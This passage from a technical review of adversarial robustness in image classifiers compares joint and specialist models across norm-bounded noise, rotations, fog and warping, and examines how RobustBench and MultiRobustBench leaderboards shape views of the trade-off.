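Zhang and colleagues also made part of this comparison, training models against l2 noise alone over the same range of sample sizes as their joint models. However, the two sets of experiments used different attack methods, and the study included no models trained against l1 or l-infinity alone.

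The best available figures, for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, allow a rough estimate. Without extra images, Croce and Hein's best joint model was 4.6 points behind their l-infinity specialist (47.4% against 52.0%). With Carmon and colleagues' extra images, Jiang and Singh's fine-tuned model was 6.4 points behind (52.7% against 59.1%). With the extra images, the specialist gained 7.1 points and the joint model 5.3. On these figures, extra data helps joint models considerably but doesn't narrow the gap.

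The comparison puts the joint model with extra images at a disadvantage, though, because it had only three epochs of training against several norms. A joint model trained from the start on the same 550,000 images might gain at least as much as the specialist did.

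## Does the gap narrow for perturbations other than norm-bounded noise?

Nearly all the comparisons of training methods, network sizes and datasets so far concern l-infinity, l2 and l1 noise. An attacker could also rotate an image, warp it, change its colours, add fog or alter its compression. These changes need not be small in any norm, since moving a sharp edge by a single pixel can turn black pixels white along its whole length. Progress on the three norms may therefore not carry over to these other changes.

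### How a rotation can hide a feature

The artificial distribution on which no classifier can resist both l-infinity and l1 noise causes almost as much trouble for l-infinity noise and rotations. For this pair, Tramèr and Boneh arranged the weak features in a grid, like pixels, and drew the strong feature $x_0$ from a narrow bell curve centred on the label. A small rotation or shift swaps $x_0$ with the feature at one of $N$ fixed positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $7\times 7=49$ positions. They proved that every classifier's average error under the two attacks is at least

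$$\frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

where the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With many positions, no classifier does much better than guessing.

The rotation hides the strong feature among the weak ones. Suppose the label is +1, so $x_0$ is close to +1. The weak features vary so widely that, with $\alpha=2$ and 3,072 of them, about seven of the 48 that a rotation can move into the position of $x_0$ fall below −1 by chance. The attacker moves one of these into that position, where it looks like a strong feature for the label −1. The real strong feature ends up among the weak ones, where a value near +1 is not unusual. L-infinity noise can produce an almost identical example with the opposite label, by shifting the weak features of an example labelled −1 towards +1. The displaced strong feature is still faintly detectable, but less so as the number of positions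 it could occupy grows.

For 49 positions, Tramèr and Boneh estimated numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across l-infinity noise and rotations, although separate classifiers can each keep their error below 10% on one of the two perturbation types.

The trade-off is milder on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the l-infinity specialist scored 71.0% against noise but only about 9% against rotations and shifts, while the rotation specialist scored about 83% against rotations and 0% against noise. Yet the max network's two accuracies totalled about 145%. Its union accuracy was 65.7%, 5.3 points below the l-infinity specialist's accuracy against noise. The gap for l-infinity and l1 noise was 5.1 points, so for this pair, at least, including a perturbation not bounded by a norm did not make the gap much wider.

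### Noise and a rotation at the same time

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one perturbation type per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an "affine attack", which mixes two types by using a fraction $\beta$ of one type's budget and $1-\beta$ of the other's. To mix rotations with l-infinity noise, they picked random rotations of up to $30\beta$ degrees and shifts of up to $3\beta$ pixels, added noise of up to $(1-\beta)\epsilon$ to each result, and kept the most damaging one.

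| Dataset and perturbation types | Union accuracy of the max network | Accuracy under the mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, l-infinity and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |

A linear classifier shows why rotations make such a difference. Halving the noise budget halves the amount by which noise can lower the classifier's score. A mixture of two kinds of noise therefore lowers the score by a weighted average of their separate effects, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Rotations don't scale this way, because the most damaging one may be small. In Tramèr and Boneh's proof, a picture has a score of 1.1, and either attack alone can lower it by at most 1.0. But the worst rotation swaps the strong feature with one neighbour, which uses 2/49 of the rotation budget when $N=49$. The attacker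 can then use 47/49 of the noise budget as well, and lower the score by almost 2.0 in total.

Mixing two norms can also greatly reduce accuracy when the classifier isn't linear. In one setting of Tramèr and Boneh's distribution, a non-linear classifier resists both l-infinity and l1 noise with a union accuracy of at least 65%, but a mixed attack reduces every classifier to guessing. The attacker uses a third of the l1 budget to move the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the l-infinity budget to cancel the weak features' correlation with the label, so the input no longer contains any information about it. The CIFAR-10 network lost only 3.1 points to mixed noise, so it behaved much more like a linear classifier.

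The 9.7-point drop in accuracy from mixing noise and rotations is a security problem, but it isn't a wider robustness gap. Mixing them enlarges the set of allowed changes, which lowers the accuracy of almost any network. Tramèr and Boneh did not train a network against the mixture itself, so there is no specialized network to compare with.

### Random rotations

Most pictures in everyday use are tilted by accident, not by an attacker. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied random rotations and shifts over their full range, together with l-infinity attacks. They proved a trade-off for an artificial distribution whose strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, and whose weak features form a pattern that a rotation moves to new positions. If a classifier's accuracy under l-infinity attack is at least $a$, its accuracy under random rotation is at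 most

$$\frac{p\,(1-a)}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.95$, an accuracy of 99% under a small-noise attack would limit accuracy under rotation to 19%. But the bound is restrictive only when accuracy under the attack is close to 100%. A classifier that uses just the strong feature, which the rotations leave in place, is right 95% of the time under either perturbation. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier that is accurate under both.

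In their experiments, training on a wider range of random rotations made it easier for small l-infinity noise to change a network's answers, and adversarial training with a larger noise budget made random rotations change them more often. This held on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. However, the networks trained on rotations had no adversarial training, so they had little robustness to l-infinity noise to lose.

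Kamath and colleagues ran a more useful test, combining the two kinds of training in a VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy under l-infinity noise of 8/255 and, separately, under random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Unaltered | l-infinity noise | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
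| Random rotations only | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotations, then adversarial | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Both at once | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Rotations, then a curriculum of both | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Training on one type after the other completely erased robustness to the first. The last row uses CuSP, the paper's own method, which rotates each picture at random, attacks the rotated picture, and trains on the result. Whenever the learning rate falls, CuSP widens the rotations (120, 150, then 180 degrees) and strengthens the noise (2/255, 4/255, then 8/255). Compared with training on the full range from the start, this added 4.4 points against noise and 9.3 against rotations, with the same network and photographs. The training method therefore caused part of the shortfall.

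This network is still 7.7 points less accurate than the adversarially trained network against noise, and 20.7 points less accurate than the rotation-trained network against rotations. Most of the shortfall on rotations is a general loss of accuracy. The network labels only 66.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and its accuracy drops just 3.5 points further when the pictures are rotated. This might happen because the network is too small for a harder task or because there is a conflict in the data.

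Designing the network to handle rotations could remove some of the difficulty. A rotation-equivariant network has layers whose outputs rotate with the image, so it doesn't need to learn each orientation separately. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) explores whether equivariant layers can also improve adversarial robustness without adversarial training.

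There is a good theoretical reason to build rotation invariance into a classifier. Kamath and colleagues point out that if rotating a picture never changes a classifier's answer, noise causes errors equally often on rotated and original pictures. A perfectly invariant classifier would therefore be as robust to a rotation followed by noise as to noise alone. But real networks are only approximately invariant. The equivariant networks that Kamath and colleagues tested still had to be trained on rotated pictures, which reduced their robustness to noise.

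### Fog, snow and other unseen attacks

Training against several norm-bounded perturbations at once might build features that are also robust to other changes. Croce and Hein tested this on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 networks and eight unseen attacks. Three of the attacks alter a few pixels, a patch and the frame around the picture, respectively. Two add fog and snow, one adds striped textures known as Gabor noise, and the last two apply elastic warping and JPEG changes. The attacker tunes each effect against the network, so the optimised fog is much more harmful than random fog.

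| Attack | Undefended | Best of the three norm specialists | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 0.1% | 40.9% (l1) | 39.5% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 41.3% (l1) | 37.7% |
| Frame | 2.6% | 26.2% (l-infinity) | 30.5% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 44.9% (l2) | 34.8% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% (l-infinity) | 33.4% |
| Gabor noise | 35.0% | 52.5% (l-infinity) | 50.2% |
| Elastic warping | 0.2% | 59.4% (l-infinity) | 58.6% |
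| JPEG | 0.0% | 25.5% (l1) | 38.7% |
| Union of all eight | 0.0% | 8.6% (l1) | 15.9% |

E-AT has nearly twice the union accuracy of the best norm specialist, yet on six of the eight attacks, one of the specialists does better. E-AT has higher union accuracy because it avoids severe weaknesses. The l-infinity specialist, for instance, scores 59.4% against warping but 5.1% against JPEG changes, so its union accuracy is only 2.0%. Max training reached a union accuracy of 15.3%, about the same as E-AT. Both beat the 8.0% of perceptual adversarial training, which tries to cover unseen attacks by training on changes that look small to people, although that result came from a different network.

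Robustness to norm-bounded noise does not always help against other perturbations. On fog, a realistic perturbation, the undefended network beat every norm-trained network, and joint training on norms with E-AT left the network 12.5 points worse than the undefended one.

Jiang and Singh report much higher figures for RAMP, with a union accuracy of 26.1% against unseen attacks, compared with 24.4% for max, 21.9% for E-AT and 19.1% for the l-infinity specialist. These figures aren't directly comparable with Croce and Hein's, because Jiang and Singh left out patches and frames, and their versions of some shared attacks appear to be much weaker. In their test, an l-infinity specialist of the same design scored 55.5% when the attacker could change a few pixels, against 7.3% in Croce and Hein's. The l1 specialist has the best union accuracy of the three specialists in Croce and Hein's test but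 the worst in Jiang and Singh's. The only finding common to both tests is that joint training on norms beats training on one norm, by about 7 points in each.

Neither test measures the robustness gap, since neither includes specialists trained against fog, snow or JPEG changes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) does include them. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, scores a network much as the competitiveness ratio does, except that it sums accuracy over six strengths of each attack before dividing by the specialists' total. The overall score averages the results for l1 noise, elastic warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 scored 14.0. The best network trained on l-infinity noise scored 42.3, and the best one trained on l2 noise scored 50.7, so it had about half the specialists'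 robustness to attacks it had never seen. Training on larger l-infinity noise eventually reduced robustness to unseen attacks. Raising the training budget from 4 to 16 brightness steps increased the score against l-infinity noise from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the mean over unseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5.

They also trained networks jointly on l-infinity and l2 noise and concluded that l2 training alone was hard to beat by adding attacks. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's results because the two studies differ in training noise and in metric. Croce and Hein's best joint model was also trained on l1 noise, which differs far more from l-infinity noise than l2 noise does. Most of that model's advantage was in union accuracy, whereas ImageNet-UA reports an average. The model's average accuracy over the eight attacks was 40.4%, only 5.5 points above the best norm specialist.

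### Adding one perturbation type at a time

Defenders can update a network when a new attack appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against l2 noise for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs each time they introduced a new attack. The new attacks were StAdv, which warps a picture by moving its pixels slightly, then l-infinity noise, then Recolor, which shifts the picture's colours.

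Their method adds a penalty to the training loss $\mathcal L(h)$:

$$\mathcal L(h)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the network's list of class scores for picture $x$, $C(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions that the current attack allows, $m$ is the number of pictures and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is large when an attack can move the scores far. Dai and colleagues proved that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is bounded by how far each attack can move the scores, plus a term that shrinks with more samples. The proof does not guarantee robustness to a new attack, because the penalty only limits how far the attack used in training can move the scores, and a new one might still move them far.

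In practice, the penalty generalized surprisingly well. Before any fine-tuning, it raised the l2-trained network's accuracy against warping from 2.1% to 48.2% and its union accuracy over all four types from 1.2% to 31.3%, and it did not reduce the network's l2 accuracy.

Warping was the first attack type added to training after l2 noise. The next table shows how accuracy against it changed as later types were added. "Sampling" means E-AT's method of picking an attack for each batch, extended to all known attacks. In the rows with the penalty, training included it from the start.

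| Fine-tuning method | Warping, after training on it | After adding l-infinity | After adding colour | Final union, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.5% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 61.5% | 47.3% | 25.8% | 19.2% |
| Sampling | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 29.4% |
| Sampling, with penalty | 65.1% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 34.9% |
| Max over all known attacks | 58.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 36.0% |

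A network forgets earlier robustness if it trains only on the newest attack. The penalty slows this forgetting but doesn't stop it. Training on the old attacks again helps more, and doing both limits the drop in robustness against warping to 6.6 points over two rounds. Forgetting therefore depends largely on the training method.

Dai and colleagues also tested 144 pairs of attacks, each with an initial attack and a new one drawn from twelve types, on a ResNet-18 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Using the penalty only during fine-tuning raised union accuracy for most pairs. The gain was 7.9 points when the attack changed from l2 noise to snow, and 8.7 points when it changed from warping to a kaleidoscope-like pattern.

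On CIFAR-10, max training from scratch on all four types reached a union accuracy of 37.4%, compared with 34.9% for the penalised sequence, but it took 61 hours instead of 27. Training from scratch also did better on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset. A cheaper penalty based on random noise improved initial training but often lowered union accuracy when Dai and colleagues used it in fine-tuning. Against all twelve types together, networks trained on a single norm did poorly whichever penalty was used. The best had a union accuracy of 8.4%, and its l-infinity accuracy had fallen from 51.0% to 40.6%.

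### Warping widens the gap, but colour changes hardly matter

Adding a perturbation type to the test can never raise union accuracy, so a lower figure after each addition does not prove that the gap has grown. The gap also depends on how accurate the specialists are, and Dai and colleagues report enough to estimate it. Their l-infinity specialist, with the same network design, scored 51.0%. Networks in the same study scored higher on the other three types, reaching 69.8% against l2 noise, 65.1% against warping and 72.4% against colour changes. The max network trained from scratch had a union accuracy of 37.4%, so its gap, measured from the l-infinity specialist, is about 13.6 points.

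For the three norms, the best joint WideResNet-28-10 trained without extra images was only 4.6 points behind its specialist. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different studies with different training losses and the four-type test has no l1 noise, but a threefold difference is too large to dismiss. Progress on norm-bounded noise has not closed the gap for a more varied set of attacks.

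Warping seems to cause most of the difference. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the l2-trained network on l2 noise and warping with the max method, its l-infinity accuracy fell from 28.4% to 12.5%. Adding l-infinity noise to the training raised it to 36.9%, 14 points below the specialist. Then adding colour changes slightly raised union accuracy over the four types, from 34.8% to 36.0%. Networks that had never trained on colour changes already resisted them well.

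A new perturbation type therefore doesn't always reopen the gap, but it does when training against it reduces robustness to the hardest type already in the set, as training against warping does for l-infinity noise. Whether that conflict is permanent remains open, because the four-type experiments used one network design and no extra training images. Nobody appears to have tested whether larger networks or more data narrow the gap when warping is included.

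## How have leaderboards shaped the debate?

Few researchers have trained large networks against several perturbation types, probably in part because the best-known leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks networks by their robustness to one type at a time. Its top scores have risen as networks and training sets have grown. Leaderboards that cover many types have fewer entries and much worse results. Researchers may therefore view the trade-off differently depending on which leaderboard they follow.

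### RobustBench's rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created *RobustBench* to give the field a single reliable test, because many papers had overstated their networks' robustness. It has separate CIFAR-10 leaderboards for l-infinity noise of 8/255, l2 noise of 0.5, and common corruptions, which are random changes such as blur and fog that no attacker has tuned. The l-infinity leaderboard for ImageNet uses a budget of 4/255.

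To enter, researchers need a public paper describing their method, and they have to share the network's weights. The network itself must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients must not be zero in general.
- It must give the same output every time it sees the same picture.
- It must not run an optimisation loop while it classifies a picture.

Networks that break these rules often make an attacker's search fail without being much harder to fool. But the rules also exclude some serious defences, such as ABS, the MNIST defence by Schott and colleagues, which breaks the third rule because it searches for the best match to each input.

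The maintainers test each network with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in order. Each one attacks only the pictures that survived the attacks before it:

1. A gradient-based attack that adjusts its own step size tries to raise the usual training loss.
2. The same attack runs with a different loss, based on the margin between class scores, which stays the same if the network scales all its scores up or down.
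3. The FAB attack looks for the smallest perturbation that turns the picture into a chosen wrong class.
4. The Square Attack uses random search and no gradients.

If a network has useful gradients, Square Attack, the last attack in AutoAttack, should cause few additional errors. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, AutoAttack prints a warning that the score may be too high. Anyone can then submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy found so far.

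### Inflated scores that shared testing exposed

This system has corrected some large errors. A defence published in 2020, which keeps only the strongest responses in each layer, had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack cut that to 18.5% and triggered the warning, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.4% by restarting the Square Attack 30 times. RobustBench also lists two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 with less than 0.3% accuracy under attack.

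AutoAttack can miss weaknesses too. In 2021, a network made by adding a new kind of layer to an existing robust one scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, when the record was 66.56%. Researchers then attacked the original network and tried the resulting pictures on the modified one, whose accuracy fell to 64.20%. The new layer had made the network less robust. Without that test, the false record would have stood until 2024, and the gap between it and any joint model would have looked 7 points wider than it was.

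Joint models have had less of this protection because RobustBench has no l1 leaderboard. Weak attacks have also been most misleading for the l1 norm. For instance, Maini and colleagues' l1 specialist looked robust until they tested it against more attacks.

### The record since 2020

The table shows successive records on RobustBench's l-infinity board for CIFAR-10. Parameter counts are approximate.

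| Date | Accuracy under attack | Network | Parameters | Added training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Real photographs |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Real photographs |
| 2023 | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated |
| 2023 | 71.07% | A modified WideResNet-70-16 | Similar | 50 million generated |
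| 2024 | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million generated |

In April 2026, the newest entries on this board were from 2024, so it did not list the vision transformer that reached 74.97% in 2025.

ImageNet scores rose even faster. In Croce and colleagues' collection of downloadable networks, the best l-infinity accuracy was 38.1% in 2020, from a WideResNet with about 70 million parameters. It rose to 47.6% in 2022, from a transformer with about 100 million parameters, and to 59.7% at the end of 2023, from one with about 200 million. The collection does not record what data these networks were trained on. It also lacks AdvXL's billion-parameter network, which Wang and colleagues reported as a new record.

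A climb like this makes it natural to think that resources mainly limit robustness. Researchers can strengthen that impression by how they present results. For example, a conference poster by Singh and colleagues plots accuracy under attack against the number of parameters.

The leaderboards show that size only partly explains the scores. In October 2020, a WideResNet-70-16 trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs scored 57.14%. By 2023, a network of the same design and size had reached 70.69% with better training and 50 million generated pictures. Increasing size while keeping the pictures fixed made a smaller difference. In a 2021 series of networks that all used 100 million generated pictures, a small ResNet-18 variant scored 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 scored 66.10%. The ResNet-18 variant beats every network on the board that trained without extra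 pictures, including some more than twenty times its size.

On ImageNet, too, Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem that scored 49.5% with fewer than 30 million parameters. That is 1.9 points better than the previous year's top model, which is more than three times larger.

Generating and training on hundreds of millions of images also takes a lot of computing power, so the leaderboards support the view that more resources improve robustness to a single norm. The scores don't show whether more resources also make different kinds of robustness easier to combine.

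### Why separate boards cannot show a trade-off

The l-infinity and l2 leaderboards each test a network against only one perturbation type, so their scores don't measure how much robustness it lost to the others. Even if the data made it impossible for any classifier to exceed 55% union accuracy, both leaderboards could have the same entries, order and rising scores as they do now.

The same design often leads or nearly leads both boards, which can be misleading. The 2023 WideResNet-70-16 has 70.69% accuracy on the l-infinity board, and a different network with the same name tops the l2 board in the collection by Croce and colleagues with 84.97%. On unaltered pictures, the l-infinity network is 93.25% accurate and the l2 network is 95.54% accurate. The boards don't show how each network performs under the other norm.

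RobustBench tests each defence against the perturbation type used in its training. Croce and colleagues designed it this way because an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, had drawn criticism for testing defences against other types. This is fair to a paper that claims only l-infinity robustness, but it leaves out the measurements that could reveal a trade-off.

The corruptions board is a partial exception, because it includes networks trained against norm-bounded noise. A WideResNet-70-16 trained on l2 noise scores 88.2% there, compared with 82.8% for its l-infinity counterpart and 73.5% for an undefended network. These scores are averages over many kinds of corruption. But on the heaviest fog, the undefended network scores 74.4%, while three networks trained specifically against l-infinity noise score between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training can therefore improve average robustness to corruptions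 while greatly reducing robustness to one of them.

### MultiRobustBench's two rankings

Dai and colleagues launched MultiRobustBench in 2023 to fill this gap, testing 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine perturbation types at twenty strengths each. The types were l1, l2 and l-infinity noise, pixel-level colour shifts, two kinds of warping, two kinds of JPEG-based change, and perturbations limited by LPIPS, the measure of visual similarity. Six networks were l-infinity or l2 specialists trained by standard methods. Five were trained jointly against the three norms, using avg, max, MSD or SAT. The other five were trained with LPIPS-based methods or with extra penalties intended to help against unseen attacks.

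One ranking uses the average competitiveness ratio, which measures accuracy relative to specialists, and the other uses the lowest ratio for any attack. The best average was 67.76, so the leading network averaged about two thirds of the specialists' accuracy, even though no entrant had trained on more than three of the nine types. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, every network scored 3.3% or less under at least one attack, below the 10% expected from guessing.

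The two rankings favour different networks. The two networks that combined the best average ratios with high accuracy on unaltered pictures, a SAT network and a specialist trained only on l2 noise, had both used extra training data. This fits the view that more data leads to broader robustness. The three networks that ranked highest on worst-case robustness ranked only fourth, fifth and sixth on average, and they had the lowest accuracy on unaltered pictures of all 16. Dai and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a trade-off between worst-case robustness and accuracy on unaltered pictures. A reader could therefore use the same 16 networks to argue either that resources are solving the problem or that a trade-off limits progress.

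Neither argument is strong. A network can have a good average while failing completely against one type, which is how an l2 specialist could do so well. The worst-case ranking can reward a network that does equally badly against every type. A program that labelled every picture "cat" would be right 10% of the time under any attack, so its worst-case ratio would be at least 10, three times the best real score. RobustBench's rules, which this benchmark shares, would bar that program for having zero gradients, but a network that nearly always gave the same answer could pass. The order of the leaders also depends on the formula. The top three reversed order when Dai and colleagues divided each network's lowest accuracy by the lowest specialist accuracy, instead of taking the lowest ratio.

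The strength of the attacks in the test also matters. The l-infinity budgets go up to about 25/255, three times what the entrants trained on, and noise of that size has reliably misled people. The l2 budgets go up to 2.5, five times the usual limit. The ratio adjusts for this difficulty, but networks still score lower for failing attacks that nobody trained them to resist.

That is also why the worst-case result is weak evidence on whether the data force a trade-off. All 16 networks were tested on several perturbation types they had not been trained on, and the two kinds of warping were generally the hardest. The best network against elastic warping had an average ratio of only 38.48 for that type. Training on warping can help a great deal, as it did in the experiments with four perturbation types.

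The MultiRobustBench website lists the same nine attacks and twenty strengths as the launch paper and invites new submissions. It covers only CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues say the computation needed for testing makes it hard to include large networks and ImageNet. To save time, they used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks to test norm-bounded perturbations.

An earlier benchmark, CARBEN (2022), applies several changes to the same picture, including l-infinity noise, rotation and shifts in hue, brightness and contrast, and searches for the most damaging order. It tests combined attacks, whereas under union accuracy the attacker can choose only one type per picture. Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN's whole-image changes are much weaker than attacks that adjust colours or positions pixel by pixel.

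### A re-test of ten RobustBench networks

In 2026, *Auto-ART* tested ten networks from RobustBench's l-infinity leaderboard under other norms. Their l-infinity scores ranged from 43.21% to 71.07%. The tests used three attacks for l-infinity, two for l2 and one for l1, each at several budgets. *Auto-ART* reports that mean accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points below l-infinity accuracy, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below. The networks were least robust under l1.

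The true drop at the usual budgets is probably much larger. The ten l-infinity scores average 63.6%, so a drop of 23.5 points leaves about 40%. Croce and Hein found far less l1 robustness in similar networks. One of the ten networks, the WideResNet-70-16 from October 2020, kept 8.1% accuracy in their l1 test, a drop of more than 57 points. Their test used an l1 budget of 12 and a stronger attack, whereas *Auto-ART* used budgets from 1 to 10 and a single older attack, EAD.

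The paper also contains errors that make its exact figures hard to trust. Three of the ten network names don't match their scores on RobustBench. One entry, for example, gives a WideResNet-28-10 an accuracy of 64.58%, which belongs to a network with more than ten times as many parameters. The abstract gives the difference between average and worst-case accuracy as 23.5 points, but the results section gives it as 11.2.

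The general finding that a high rank on the l-infinity leaderboard does not imply robustness to l1 noise still holds. But all ten networks were trained only against l-infinity noise, so the test measures how well their robustness transfers to l1 noise, not the robustness gap.

### One joint model, four different gaps

Comparing records from different sources can make the robustness gap look enormous. The best union accuracy for a ResNet-18 under the three norms is the 44.9% that Jiang and Singh reached with RAMP. The gap depends heavily on which l-infinity specialist serves as the standard:

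| l-infinity specialist | Accuracy | Gap to the joint ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 48.1% | 3.2 points |
| ResNet-18, best on RobustBench without extra pictures | 52.5% | 7.6 points |
| ResNet-18 variant, 100 million generated pictures | 58.5% | 13.6 points |
| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million generated pictures | 73.7% | 28.8 points |

Only the first row is close to a like-for-like comparison. The last row mixes any trade-off with the effects of a network more than thirty times larger, a far bigger training set and better training.

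The same problem affects the highest union accuracy overall. RAMP's 53.3% is 20.4 points below RobustBench's l-infinity record, but Jiang and Singh reached it by fine-tuning the model that held the record in October 2020 with 65.87%. About 7.8 of the 20.4 points therefore come from later improvements in specialist models.

RobustBench has probably made such comparisons more common, though it wasn't designed to. Its downloadable collection includes the networks from Carmon et al. and Gowal et al. that served as starting points for joint models. A small research group can adapt one of these into a strong joint model in a few hours. As a result, the best-known joint models were briefly adapted from networks that others spent much longer optimising for a single norm.

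The choice of perturbation budgets also affects which training methods look better. At Tramèr and Boneh's budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity and about 7.8 for l1, the l1 specialist was less accurate than the l-infinity specialist, so the gap was measured against the l1 specialist's accuracy. At today's usual budgets of 8/255 and 12, the l-infinity specialist is less accurate, so the gap is measured against its accuracy instead. A method that gives up some l1 accuracy to gain l-infinity accuracy will therefore usually look better at the newer budgets and worse at the older ones, even if it is no better at combining the two kinds of robustness.

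Methods can also become specialised to the usual perturbation budgets. For example, E-AT trains without l2 noise and falls far behind other methods when the l2 budget is larger than usual. A leaderboard with one fixed set of budgets would not reveal this weakness.

Finally, progress on the two problems is hard to compare because one has attracted far more entries. RobustBench's l-infinity board for CIFAR-10 alone lists 98 defended networks, while MultiRobustBench started with 16, of which only five were trained on several norms. A low record for joint models may therefore just mean that few people have tried to beat it.

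Croce and colleagues mentioned a possible future leaderboard for robustness to several norms, but RobustBench's submission code accepts only l-infinity, l2 and corruptions. Anyone could already measure the union accuracy of RobustBench's networks, since their weights are public. To test the trade-off itself, a leaderboard would have to list every joint model beside specialists of the same size, trained on the same images for the same time.
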